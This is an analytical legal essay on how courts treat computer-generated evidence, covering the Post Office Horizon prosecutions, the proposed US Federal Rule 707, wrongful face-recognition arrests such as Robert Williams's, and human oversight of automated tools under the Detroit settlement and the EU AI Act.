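People usually defend the presumption by saying that computers nearly always work. Even if they do, they can still be wrong in most of the cases that reach court. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, which makes 144,000 balances a year. The software creates a false shortfall in one of every 2,000 balances, and theft causes a real shortfall in one of every 4,000. That gives 72 false shortfalls and 36 real ones. The software is right about 99.95% of balances, but two-thirds of the shortfalls are false. Prosecutors bring cases only over shortfalls, so the relevant error rate is the one among shortfalls,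 as in the checkpoint problem.

### Section 69 and its repeal

England used to put the burden on the party offering the record. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who wanted to use a statement in a computer-produced document to prove a fact first had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all relevant times, or that any fault did not affect the document. A certificate signed by someone responsible for running the computer could satisfy both conditions.

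Judges did not ask for much proof that a machine was working properly. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, prosecutors relied on till rolls that contained no record of a sale. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted the evidence of a store detective who knew the tills but was not a computer expert. In 1997 it considered a breath tester with an inaccurate clock, and held that the inaccuracy did not matter because it did not affect the alcohol reading.

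In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section missed the main cause of inaccurate records, which was people entering wrong data. It drew on the evidence scholar Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors either are obvious at once or come from the data entered. It also noted that a party who received a document from someone else's computer might have no way of certifying it, and that computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify with confidence. After repeal, it expected courts to fall back on an old common-law presumption that mechanical instruments were in working order, which judges had applied to devices such as traffic lights and speedometers.

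Parliament repealed section 69 with effect from April 2000. A 1995 Act had already removed a similar requirement in civil courts. When a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires proof that the information was accurate, but it expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

The Commission was right that a manager's certificate proves little about a complex program, but this was at least as good a reason to demand better proof as to demand none. Tapper's view does not hold for large accounting systems, where a bug can produce an ordinary-looking number. In one fault that emerged in 2015, a post office worker in Scotland tried to confirm a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond, so the worker kept pressing Enter. The software recorded another delivery each time, and the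 accounts showed £24,000 that had never arrived.

### The Horizon prosecutions

That fault was in Horizon, a Fujitsu system that the Post Office was installing in its branches when section 69 was repealed. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used it for sales and accounts. If Horizon showed more cash than was in the branch, the Post Office generally required them to make up the difference. They could call a helpline, but the system had no option for disputing a shortfall when they signed off their accounts.

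English law lets organisations bring their own prosecutions, so the Post Office was the supposed victim, investigator and prosecutor in the same case. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, roughly 700 of them in Post Office prosecutions.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, had repeatedly phoned for help as shortfalls mounted. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself. In 2007 a High Court judge found no flaw in the Horizon system and held that the shortfall of about £23,000 was "real, not illusory". The order for costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him. In this civil case the judge did consider whether Horizon worked, but without the records that might have shown that it did not.

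The Post Office charged Seema Misra with stealing more than £74,000 from her branch in West Byfleet. She had a lawyer and an expert witness. The expert could describe how Horizon might have gone wrong, but he lacked the data to show that it had. The defence applied to have the case stopped on the grounds of inadequate disclosure, but judges refused. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, testified for the prosecution. The prosecutor also relied on Horizon's use in thousands of other branches, which could not show whether the system had no faults or only rare ones. In October 2010 the jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

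That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had hidden discrepancies in about 60 branches' accounts, and noted that it might affect cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Nobody told Misra's lawyers. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one she had used, so it did not explain her shortfall, but it would have given her expert a real bug to cite instead of a hypothesis. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had breached his duties as an expert witness by failing to disclose bugs he knew about.

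### What *Bates* and *Hamilton* decided

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led a group of 555 claimants who sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions. He called the original version "not remotely robust" and found that its 2010 successor still had significant problems. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

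Much of this came from Fujitsu's known error log, where support staff described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office initially resisted disclosing it. Once the claimants' expert had the log, he could connect reported symptoms with particular bugs and look for affected branches. The judge rejected the Post Office's competing statistical argument that, given Horizon's huge volume of transactions, bugs could explain only a small part of the losses.

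The claimants overcame the presumption, but few defendants could do so the same way. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, and about £46 million of that went on legal and funding costs.

The Court of Appeal then quashed 39 of 42 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It found that the Post Office knew of serious doubts about Horizon but had failed to investigate them properly or disclose them. The court held that where Horizon's reliability was essential to the case, the defendants could not have had a fair trial and the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. It added that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a definite loss and leaving defendants to prove that no money was missing. The other three appeals failed because the court found that Horizon evidence had not been essential in those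 cases. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute.

In *Hamilton*, the court mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose. The judgment is sometimes cited as proof that the presumption caused these convictions, but it does not go that far. Many defendants pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge, so no jury considered the computer evidence against them. In Misra's trial, the prosecution did call a witness to defend Horizon. The presumption still made the Post Office's failures easy to get away with, because the law of evidence does not require a prosecutor to say anything about a computer's reliability.

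Capture, an earlier accounting program used in Post Office branches in the 1990s, shows that section 69 was not a dependable safeguard either. The section was still in force then, but a prosecutor could have complied with it by producing a certificate from someone who sincerely believed that the software worked. Patricia Owen was convicted in 1998 of theft from her branch in Kent. A computer expert instructed by her lawyers had written a scathing report on Capture, but the jury never heard it. In 2024 the consultancy Kroll, which the government had hired to investigate, found a reasonable likelihood that Capture had created shortfalls. Owen had died by then. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, referred her conviction to the Court of Appeal, and Capture became the subject of appeals in 2026.

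### Which devices deserve a presumption

There is a good case for keeping some presumption of reliability. Courts receive enormous numbers of phone bills, bank statements and time-stamped images, most of which nobody has reason to dispute. If the prosecution had to prove that every device was reliable, it would spend money on witnesses who say the same thing in each trial. Guilty defendants could also escape conviction because of an error in a certificate, even when the record was obviously right.

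There are fairly good grounds for presuming that the evidential breath testers in British police stations work correctly. The government approves each model, and police use the lower of two readings. The instrument also checks itself against a known alcohol standard before and after each driver's samples, and the printout shows the results. The reading can still be wrong, but the driver can find out whether the instrument passed those checks without the manufacturer's confidential records.

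Horizon had nothing comparable. It performed many tasks, engineers kept changing it, and a wrong balance looked like a right one. Accounting software is as routine as a breath tester, so familiarity is a poor guide to whether a device should be presumed reliable. It is more useful to ask whether someone has checked the device against a known answer, whether the opposing party can see the record of that check, and whether an error would show up some other way.

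In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on computer evidence in criminal cases. The ministry acknowledged that the presumption had been hard to rebut, and asked how to treat software-generated evidence without obstructing the use of routine digital material such as text messages. It also asked how other countries dealt with the problem. The call closed that April and did not itself change the presumption. Judges could narrow the presumption because it comes from common law, but a statute would be more likely to set out what prosecutors must disclose.

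A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had already proposed one solution to the ministry. The party relying on a system would first disclose records that a competent operator should have anyway, such as security audits and logs of known errors and changes. The opponent would not need to identify a fault to get them. If those records gave reason for doubt, the party relying on the system would have to prove that it was reliable. This would be easy for a well-run system. It would be harder for an operator who had no error log, but a court ought to know that the log is missing before it convicts someone on the system's evidence.

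### Rule 707 as published

The American federal rules contain no general presumption that computers work, but a party may avoid Rule 702's burden of proof by presenting a machine's conclusion without an expert. According to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party in a civil case who offers an AI-generated estimate of damages usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic.

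In August 2025 the federal rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707 to stop this. It covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. The judge could admit that evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives one example of what the rule was meant to cover, an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The evidence committee had voted eight to one to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting.

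The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and heard witnesses at two hearings. Fifty-nine of the comments arrived by the February deadline. Furman, the committee's chair, told its May meeting that only three of these supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, warned that the rule could impose new hurdles on location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. The drafters had partly anticipated this by applying the rule only where a human giving the same evidence would need to be an expert. Nobody needs expertise to say what a security camera recorded, but location data can require a good deal of analysis, and lawyers would have argued about whether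 the rule covered it. The exemption for simple instruments was also vague. A modern bathroom scale contains software, and few people would call a breath tester simple, though it is a scientific instrument.

Others doubted that there was a problem to solve. One witness searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no example of anyone offering generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The Justice Department likewise called the problem anticipatory. The federal defenders replied that they were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought it was happening now, especially in criminal cases.

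The defenders' experience seems more informative than the case search. A search finds only disputes that led a judge to write an opinion, and most American defendants plead guilty. A lawyer who doesn't realise that an investigator's chart came from an AI tool won't object to it. The search also covered only generative AI, so it missed face recognition.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates for free enterprise, supported the rule's aim but argued that its text would probably have the opposite effect and encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers might take a rule on how to admit a machine's conclusion without an expert as a suggestion to try it. The committee had seen this danger, and in November 2025 it provisionally added a warning to the explanatory note that the standards would be difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet without expert testimony. Commenters on the other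 side worried about this need for experts, because experts cost money and richer litigants could use the rule to exhaust poorer ones.

### The redraft and the delay

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability to the judge. Another also required the expert to testify at trial, so that the opponent could cross-examine them. Members preferred a middle version, which ordinarily requires an expert but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. Roth, who attended as a guest, pointed out that this version uses the word "providing" for the expert requirement, and assumed that a written statement might be enough in some cases.

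Among its smaller changes, the preferred version would require proponents to give reasonable notice so that opponents could prepare a response. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, since defendants may not know before trial that they will need an expert. The committee also replaced the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts of which a court can take judicial notice, such as a distance on Google Maps. The Justice Department found judicial notice too subjective to protect accepted technologies, and preferred no rule at all.

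The largest change was to replace "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence". Following a 2020 statute, the new draft defined this as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The change was meant to exclude emails, faxes and plain extractions of data from phones. In an example Furman records from the discussion, Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones, may simply copy a phone's contents. But software used to decide which of the phone's contacts matter most is doing analysis that normally requires an expert.

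The definition does not always distinguish tasks as that example does. It would probably exclude Horizon, because an accounting system that adds up transactions does not make predictions or recommendations in any ordinary sense. Such a system can still produce a false balance that sends someone to prison. The published version was more likely to cover Horizon, at least if a court decided that reconstructing a branch's accounts required an accountant. By narrowing the rule to AI, the committee met the complaints about breadth but gave up much of the rule's protection against faulty conventional software. It might have done better to define the rule only by whether a human would need expertise to reach the same conclusion.

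Because the changes were substantial, the committee would have had to publish the rule again before adopting it, and it decided not to do so yet. Members wanted advice from technologists on the definition, and from lawyers on how a party could prove reliability and whether anyone needed the rule. The panels met in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), panellists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

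Any rule is therefore years away. The committee had calculated that a companion rule on deepfakes, if published in summer 2026, could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, if the committee published Rule 707 in summer 2027, it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

### A burden that moves in two steps

The companion rule, a draft Rule 901(c), would divide the burden of proof. Someone who claims that a recording is an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. At present, testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video is usually enough for the jury to see it, even though a good fake would fool that witness.

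This resembles the English presumption, and Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department saw the same difficulty in it. She asked how an opponent could ever produce the initial evidence if fakes are undetectable. Capra, the committee's reporter, suggested that a recording's history, such as the device it came from, might help. Furman thought that a defendant's sworn statement that he was not the person in the video might be enough.

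His answer would largely fix a presumption about computers. A subpostmaster who had not seen Fujitsu's error log could still swear that she had counted the cash and taken none, and produce a list of her calls to the helpline. If that were enough to make the Post Office prove that Horizon was reliable, the presumption would still save time in uncontested cases but would not trap people who had a real dispute. Every defendant might sign such a statement, but a court could reduce that risk by asking for specific detail beyond a bare denial.

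The committee also has not decided whether deepfakes need a rule. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* reports that an OpenAI policy adviser told the October meeting she did not expect there to be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images. If she is right, challenges may be rare partly because some fakes go unnoticed.

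### The officer who pressed the button

Suppose a police officer testifies at a robbery trial that she put an image from a shop camera into a face-recognition program, which named the defendant. She followed the instructions, but she does not know how the program compares faces, how often it is wrong, or how it performs on dark images taken from above. There are at least four views on what the law should do with her evidence.

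The Justice Department thinks existing rules are good enough. It argues that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. Rule 701 also bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on technical knowledge, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that is likely to mislead more than it helps. A defence lawyer who raised these rules should have a good chance of keeping the match out. But the prosecutor could reply that the officer is only reporting what appeared on a screen, not giving an opinion. The outcome would depend on the judge and on whether the defence thought to object.

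If the law always required an expert, the officer's evidence would not be enough. The prosecutor would have to find someone who understands the program, and under the strictest draft that person would have to face cross-examination at trial. The rule is clear, and an overworked defence lawyer could use it easily. It would be harsher on a poor defendant who wanted to use the same program to show that the man on camera was someone else. It could also become a formality if a vendor's employee went from trial to trial describing neural networks in general terms. The middle version of Rule 707 carries less risk of burdening poor defendants because it allows other proof. The prosecutor might offer published test results, for example, but would struggle to show without an expert that those tests apply to a dark image from a high camera.

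A third group wants standards written specifically for machines. Several commenters on Rule 707, including the witness who searched the case law, thought it should be independent of Rule 702. Ontario is moving in this direction for civil cases. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the subcommittee that drafted the proposals, describes a framework requiring parties to disclose the AI system, how its developers trained it and the prompts used. The Toronto Lawyers' Association replied that judges could already apply the existing rules to AI evidence. For the face match, a specific list would be better than general words like "reliable principles and methods", because the officer's side would know in advance that it had to produce the original image, any edits, the threshold and the relevant error rates.

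Capra objects that the same software would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it. He also thinks judges are managing well with Rule 702. The agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules include two examples. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal judge in Delaware excluded an expert's use of patent scores because the expert could not explain how the tool calculated them. In *Matter of Weber*, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, but could not remember what he had typed. The New York court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt. These cases show that judges can handle unexplained software when an expert is there to be questioned, but they don't show much about cases like the officer's, where the rules have a gap. Applying a special list to both situations could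 answer the objection about double standards, but it would mean amending Rule 702 again so soon after 2023.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes using hearsay law instead. The officer could not normally testify that a bystander had told her the defendant did it. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that she could not repeat a program's conclusion either. His summary of the proposal, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), gives a similar example of an officer who reports that ChatGPT identified the perpetrator. He would still admit some AI evidence, and he thinks the exceptions to the hearsay rule are surprisingly well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad.

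His proposal deals with the officer's second-hand account more neatly than any of the others. Every trial lawyer knows how to object to hearsay, so the defence would not have to know anything about the software. The court would exclude the match unless the prosecutor found an exception to the hearsay rule. Roth and the committee both think hearsay law is the wrong tool, because nobody can cross-examine a program. Their objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the rule would still keep out the officer's account, whatever the reason for having the rule.

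The exceptions are a bigger problem. The residual exception, Rule 807, admits a statement that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To apply it to a face match, the judge would have to look at error rates and test conditions, just as under Rule 702. The business records exception is worse because it admits records that an organisation makes regularly unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. A prosecutor would struggle to use it for a face search run for one investigation, but for an automated system that produces reports every day, it could bring back the presumption used against the subpostmasters. Judges would also still have to decide what counts as AI, the question that troubled the panellists in Boston.

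On the officer's evidence alone, I would prefer the middle version of Rule 707 to the present rules, because it requires the prosecutor to prove reliability even if the defence knows nothing about the software.

The rule would work even better if it covered any program that draws conclusions only an expert witness could offer in court, whether or not anyone calls the program AI.

All four approaches apply only when a party offers the machine's conclusion as evidence. If a prosecutor in a case like Francisco Arteaga's calls the eyewitness and never mentions the face search, no one has to prove that the software was right, even though the witness might never have seen the defendant's photograph without the search.

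## Where humans stand between the machine and the ruling

When face-recognition software picks the wrong person, several people usually get a chance to notice before a court rules. Whether they can catch the mistake depends on when they see the result and what other information they see with it.

### In the loop, on the loop and after the event

A human in the loop must act before a machine's output takes effect, like a judge who reads a risk score and then sets bail. A human on the loop supervises a system that can act without them and may step in, like someone who monitors automatic speeding fines and can suspend the system. After-the-fact review begins once the output has taken effect, usually because the person affected appeals.

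A person in the loop can prevent harm in an individual case, for example by noticing that the suspect is much taller than the man in the video. But they see one case at a time, and may not realise that the software makes unusually many errors with one group. A supervisor on the loop can spot that pattern if someone counts the errors, but will rarely look closely enough at a single case to save an innocent suspect. A reviewer after the event often has the most information, including the affected person's own account, but hears only from people who complain and can't undo harm such as a night in jail.

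Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system, MIDAS, that left nearly all the checking until afterwards. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the system accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Even when a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong. The difference between the two rates does not show how many mistakes the reviewers caught, because their cases may have differed from the ones the system handled alone.

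Some scholars count a person as in the loop only if they have real influence over the decision. Crootof and colleagues deliberately also count people who approve everything, because laws often require a human without ensuring that the human can do anything useful. They cite *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which collects more than forty government policies on human oversight.

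*How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes using human experts only on appeal, so they spend their time on decisions that somebody disputes. This could work well for parking fines, because drivers know where they parked and can get their money back. It is poorly suited to arrests because much of the harm happens before any appeal. A guilty person also won't appeal when the software wrongly clears them.

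A law that requires a human at the final step can also miss a decision that a machine made earlier. The EU's general data protection law restricts significant decisions made "solely" by automated means. Crootof and colleagues cite Reuben Binns and Michael Veale's criticism that this restriction overlooks automated steps that shape a later human decision. In a face search, for example, a person may make the final choice from a short list after the software has ruled out almost everyone else.

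### Nine jobs for a human

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a human involved. Only some of them concern accuracy.

| Job | What it might look like in a court case |
|---|---|
| Correct the output | An analyst notices that someone mislabelled a DNA sample |
| Take over when the system fails | Court staff assess defendants themselves when the risk-score software breaks down |
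| Justify the decision | A judge gives reasons for a sentence |
| Respect the person's dignity | A defendant speaks to the person who will decide whether to jail him |
| Take responsibility | A detective swears to a warrant application and can be sued over it |
| Show that something has been done | A supervisor initials every report |
| Slow the system down | A signature requirement limits how many face searches police can run |
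| Keep a human in work | A court retains its stenographers alongside transcription software |
| Connect the system with its users | A probation officer enters a defendant's answers and explains the score |

A person can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. A sentencing judge can listen to a defendant and give reasons, but usually can't tell whether a risk score gives too much weight to age. A statistician might find that fault quickly, but has no authority to pass sentence. Crootof and colleagues point out that the jobs also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand how the machine reached it but need not be able to change it, and someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither that understanding nor the power to change the result.

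Blame can easily fall on the wrong person. The researcher M.C. Elish calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the nearest operator takes the blame and shields the system and the people who designed or bought it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

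Lawmakers may also have good reasons to involve a human even when doing so makes decisions less accurate. Crootof and colleagues suggest that even if a program could predict reoffending better than a judge, dignity and the need to give reasons might justify keeping the judge central to sentencing. The argument is serious, but it gives a court no reason to think the judge has checked the program's prediction.

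### Following a face-recognition lead

Suppose police have a still from a security camera and no suspect. A face search produces a lead, which several people then handle in turn. In some forces, one person does the first two of these jobs.

| Person | What they usually see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Software operator | The original image, any edits, the settings and the list of candidates | Whether the image is good enough to search, and whether an edit changed the face |
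| Examiner | The still beside the candidates' photographs | Whether a scar, an ear or the shape of the face rules someone out |
| Detective | One name and photograph, and the case file | Where the person was at the time, and whether anything else links them to the crime |
| Judge who signs the warrant | A sworn application from the police, with no reply from the suspect | Whether the stated facts justify an arrest, and where they came from |
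| Trial judge | Evidence and arguments from both sides | Whether the match, or an identification that followed it, is fit for the jury to hear |
| Jury | Only the evidence that the judge admits | Whether the witness is convincing, and whether the other evidence fits |

The people with the most power to stop the case generally know the least about the search. An operator knows that the face was dark and half hidden but cannot refuse a warrant. The judge who can refuse it may see only a sentence saying that police identified a suspect. The trial judge can hear from experts, but only if the defence knows about the search and challenges it. If the prosecution relies only on an eyewitness, jurors may see her confidently identify the defendant without learning why his photograph was in the line-up. In most American cases, the checks by the trial judge and jury never happen because the defendant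 pleads guilty.

### Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The police report, as quoted in PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, says that officers sent off images and that "Facial Recognition came back with a hit". The system had matched the images to Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match.

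The ACLU describes how the lead gained credibility as the investigation went on. Detroit police sent a blurry still to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driving-licence photograph of Williams. Detroit officers put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had not witnessed the theft and had seen the thief only in the same footage. After she picked Williams, a detective applied for an arrest warrant. The ACLU says he left out facts that would have shown the magistrate that neither the match nor the line-up was reliable. This is the plaintiff's account, and the city later settled without admitting liability.

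Everyone in this sequence could reasonably have thought that someone else was doing the checking. The State Police warned in their report that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest, so they could expect the detective to investigate. The contractor had to say who looked like the man in the video, and could suppose that police had their own grounds for suspecting someone in the line-up. The detective could then rely on what looked like an eyewitness, and the magistrate on the detective's oath. The documents listed in *Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (Tarrant, 2024) suggest that county prosecutors had also handled the case, which may have made the application look more thoroughly checked than it was.

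The line-up repeated the comparison the software had already made, so it did not independently confirm the match, though it appeared to. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls such a procedure a "rigged lineup". An eyewitness who had seen the thief in person would have added at least some new information, and records showing where Williams was that day would have added much more.

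Even the later correction was incomplete, because prosecutors dropped the case but kept the right to charge Williams again (Hour Detroit, *A Local Case Amplifies Opposition To Facial Recognition Technology*). He sued in 2021, and the city eventually paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

A careless detective may explain one or two of these arrests, but a department that allowed this procedure was likely to produce more. Michael Oliver, another Detroit man wrongly arrested after a face search, alleged in *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021) that the same detective had obtained the warrant in his case. But the ACLU says the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and did not train officers in its dangers. A third false arrest, of a woman who was eight months pregnant, followed a nearly identical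 pattern, according to the ACLU of Michigan.

### What the 2024 settlement changed

The settlement changes what several people in the chain see and do, and the court can enforce it for four years. It is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

- **Operator and examiner:** police may run a search only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions. A search in a case like Williams's, which began as shoplifting, would be forbidden. The examiner must reject unsuitable images, and a second examiner and a supervisor must also sign off on any lead.
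- **Detective:** a lead is not enough for a line-up, and a lead plus a line-up is not enough for an arrest. The detective needs other reliable evidence and written approval from two commanding officers.
- **Witness:** only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up. It can't include the photograph that the search found, and the officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect.
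- **Warrant judge:** police must attach the lead report to any warrant application for a person it names. It shows the original image and any edited version, and lists anything that may have made the search less reliable, such as poor light.
- **Prosecutor:** if police used face recognition at any stage and someone is charged, the prosecutor must receive the search forms. The ACLU expects this to help defence lawyers obtain them too.

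The report must also state how many other photographs of the same person were in the database. This is one of the few facts about a search that a person with no technical training can use to question it. For example, if a database holds six photographs of a man and the search returns only an old one, a judge can ask why the other five did not match.

The requirement for other evidence is probably the most valuable change, because extra reviewers can add much less protection than they appear to. If three reviewers each miss one wrong match in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one wrong match in 1,000 gets past all three. But one in ten still gets through if the same blurred faces fool all of them. Detroit's second examiner looks at the same images as the first, and the policy does not require that the first examiner's answer be hidden from the second. A phone record that places the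 suspect across town can expose a mistake that everyone comparing the photographs would miss.

The settlement is also meant to provide oversight of the system as a whole. Detroit police must send their civilian board a weekly report with the number of searches, the crimes involved, and how many searches produced a lead. The required figures do not include how many leads turned out to be wrong, so a board member could see the number of leads rise without being able to tell whether the software was getting more useful or less accurate. The annual report must mention relevant lawsuits, but these reveal only the mistakes that someone could afford to sue over, often years later.

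The police had to audit past arrests and warrants that followed a face-recognition lead, going back to February 2017. If a case rested only on a lead, or only on a lead and a line-up, they had to tell the prosecutor. Such an audit does not depend on a complaint, so it can help people who never knew that software had flagged them.

### When the judge consults the tool

The judge who signed Williams's warrant had to assess evidence someone else had brought. Some judges use a tool themselves, and then the parties may not argue over its output as they would over other evidence.

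Risk scores are an intermediate case. A court system usually chooses the tool and staff run it, but the defendant can often see the score and dispute the answers behind it. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court described COMPAS as one tool among several and said that judges could rely on parts of the assessment while rejecting others. A judge is well placed to correct some mistakes. If a defendant's score is higher because he missed two hearings while he was in hospital, the judge can take that into account, but can't work out from the courtroom whether the tool overestimates risk for everyone like him.

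Judges may also have personal reasons not to overrule a score. Crootof and colleagues describe doctors who must consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids. The company that makes it insists that its score does not replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution. A judge's position is less extreme, but if a judge releases a "high risk" defendant who then commits a serious crime, everyone will know about the warning, whereas the mistake of detaining someone who would not have committed a crime stays hidden.

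When a judge's chambers use generative AI, the parties may barely be able to tell. Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, more than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by document review, at 15.5%.

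Very few judges reported using AI for the ruling itself. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that of 112 respondents, 1.8% (about two judges) used it to "make decisions" and 4.5% (about five) to "inform decisions". These numbers are too small for a reliable estimate of the whole judiciary, and judges may be reluctant to admit to this kind of use. The categories also overlap. A judge who asks a program to summarise a trial transcript may call this document review, but the summary can still influence the decision.

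The survey offers another sign that judges are unsure what counts as AI. About 38% had never used any of the AI tools on the researchers' list, yet 50.9% said they did not use AI in their work. Some apparently use an AI feature in a legal database without thinking of it as AI. Judges may also not know whether their staff use AI, and one replied, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." About a fifth of judges formally prohibited AI use in their chambers, a third permitted or encouraged it, and a quarter had no official policy.

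Anyone with a legal database can catch an AI tool's fake citations. One judge in the survey described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. If such an error reaches a published ruling, the losing side has a strong reason to check for it. An important witness concession missing from the summary of a long transcript is much harder to notice. Judges use summaries to avoid rereading the transcript, and the parties may not know that a summary exists.

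A judge who asks a chatbot about a disputed fact creates a more serious problem. Nobody can object to a question the judge asks privately, whereas if a party offers a program's answer as evidence, the other side can question its reliability and the judge has to rule on the objection. Under the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, judges may not independently investigate the facts of a case, which should rule this out in most circumstances. The New York court in *Matter of Weber* also ran Copilot itself, but to test an expert's method, and it described the results in its decision, where the parties could see them.

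A judge's errors also carry more authority than a lawyer's. As Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, said in Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?*, "When we sign an order, if there's something wrong in it, that's the law." An appeals court can correct the order, but it usually sees only the judge's stated reasons. If those reasons are coherent, the court is unlikely to discover that they came from a faulty summary. A judge could reduce this risk by telling the parties about any AI summary that matters to the ruling and letting them correct it first.

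### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence), override the result, and stop the system.

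The Act's high-risk list covers many of the tools discussed here. It includes face searches of the kind that led to Williams, AI that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, and some tools for predicting reoffending. It also includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to the facts, and similar tools used in arbitration and other dispute resolution. Software for administrative tasks, such as removing names from published judgments, is generally not on the list.

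Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. Providers had to make oversight possible, but organisations using the system only had to follow the provider's instructions. They did not have to train the overseer or give that person any authority. Article 26 of the final Act partly answers this criticism by requiring these organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

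Their other objections still apply. The draft gave the overseer a long list of things to understand and notice, which could overload them and make them easy to blame when something went wrong. It also expected human oversight to protect fundamental rights, but gave no clear way to measure whether it had. Cases in which a judge wrongly accepted a program's analysis are much harder to count than the crashes a railway regulator tracks.

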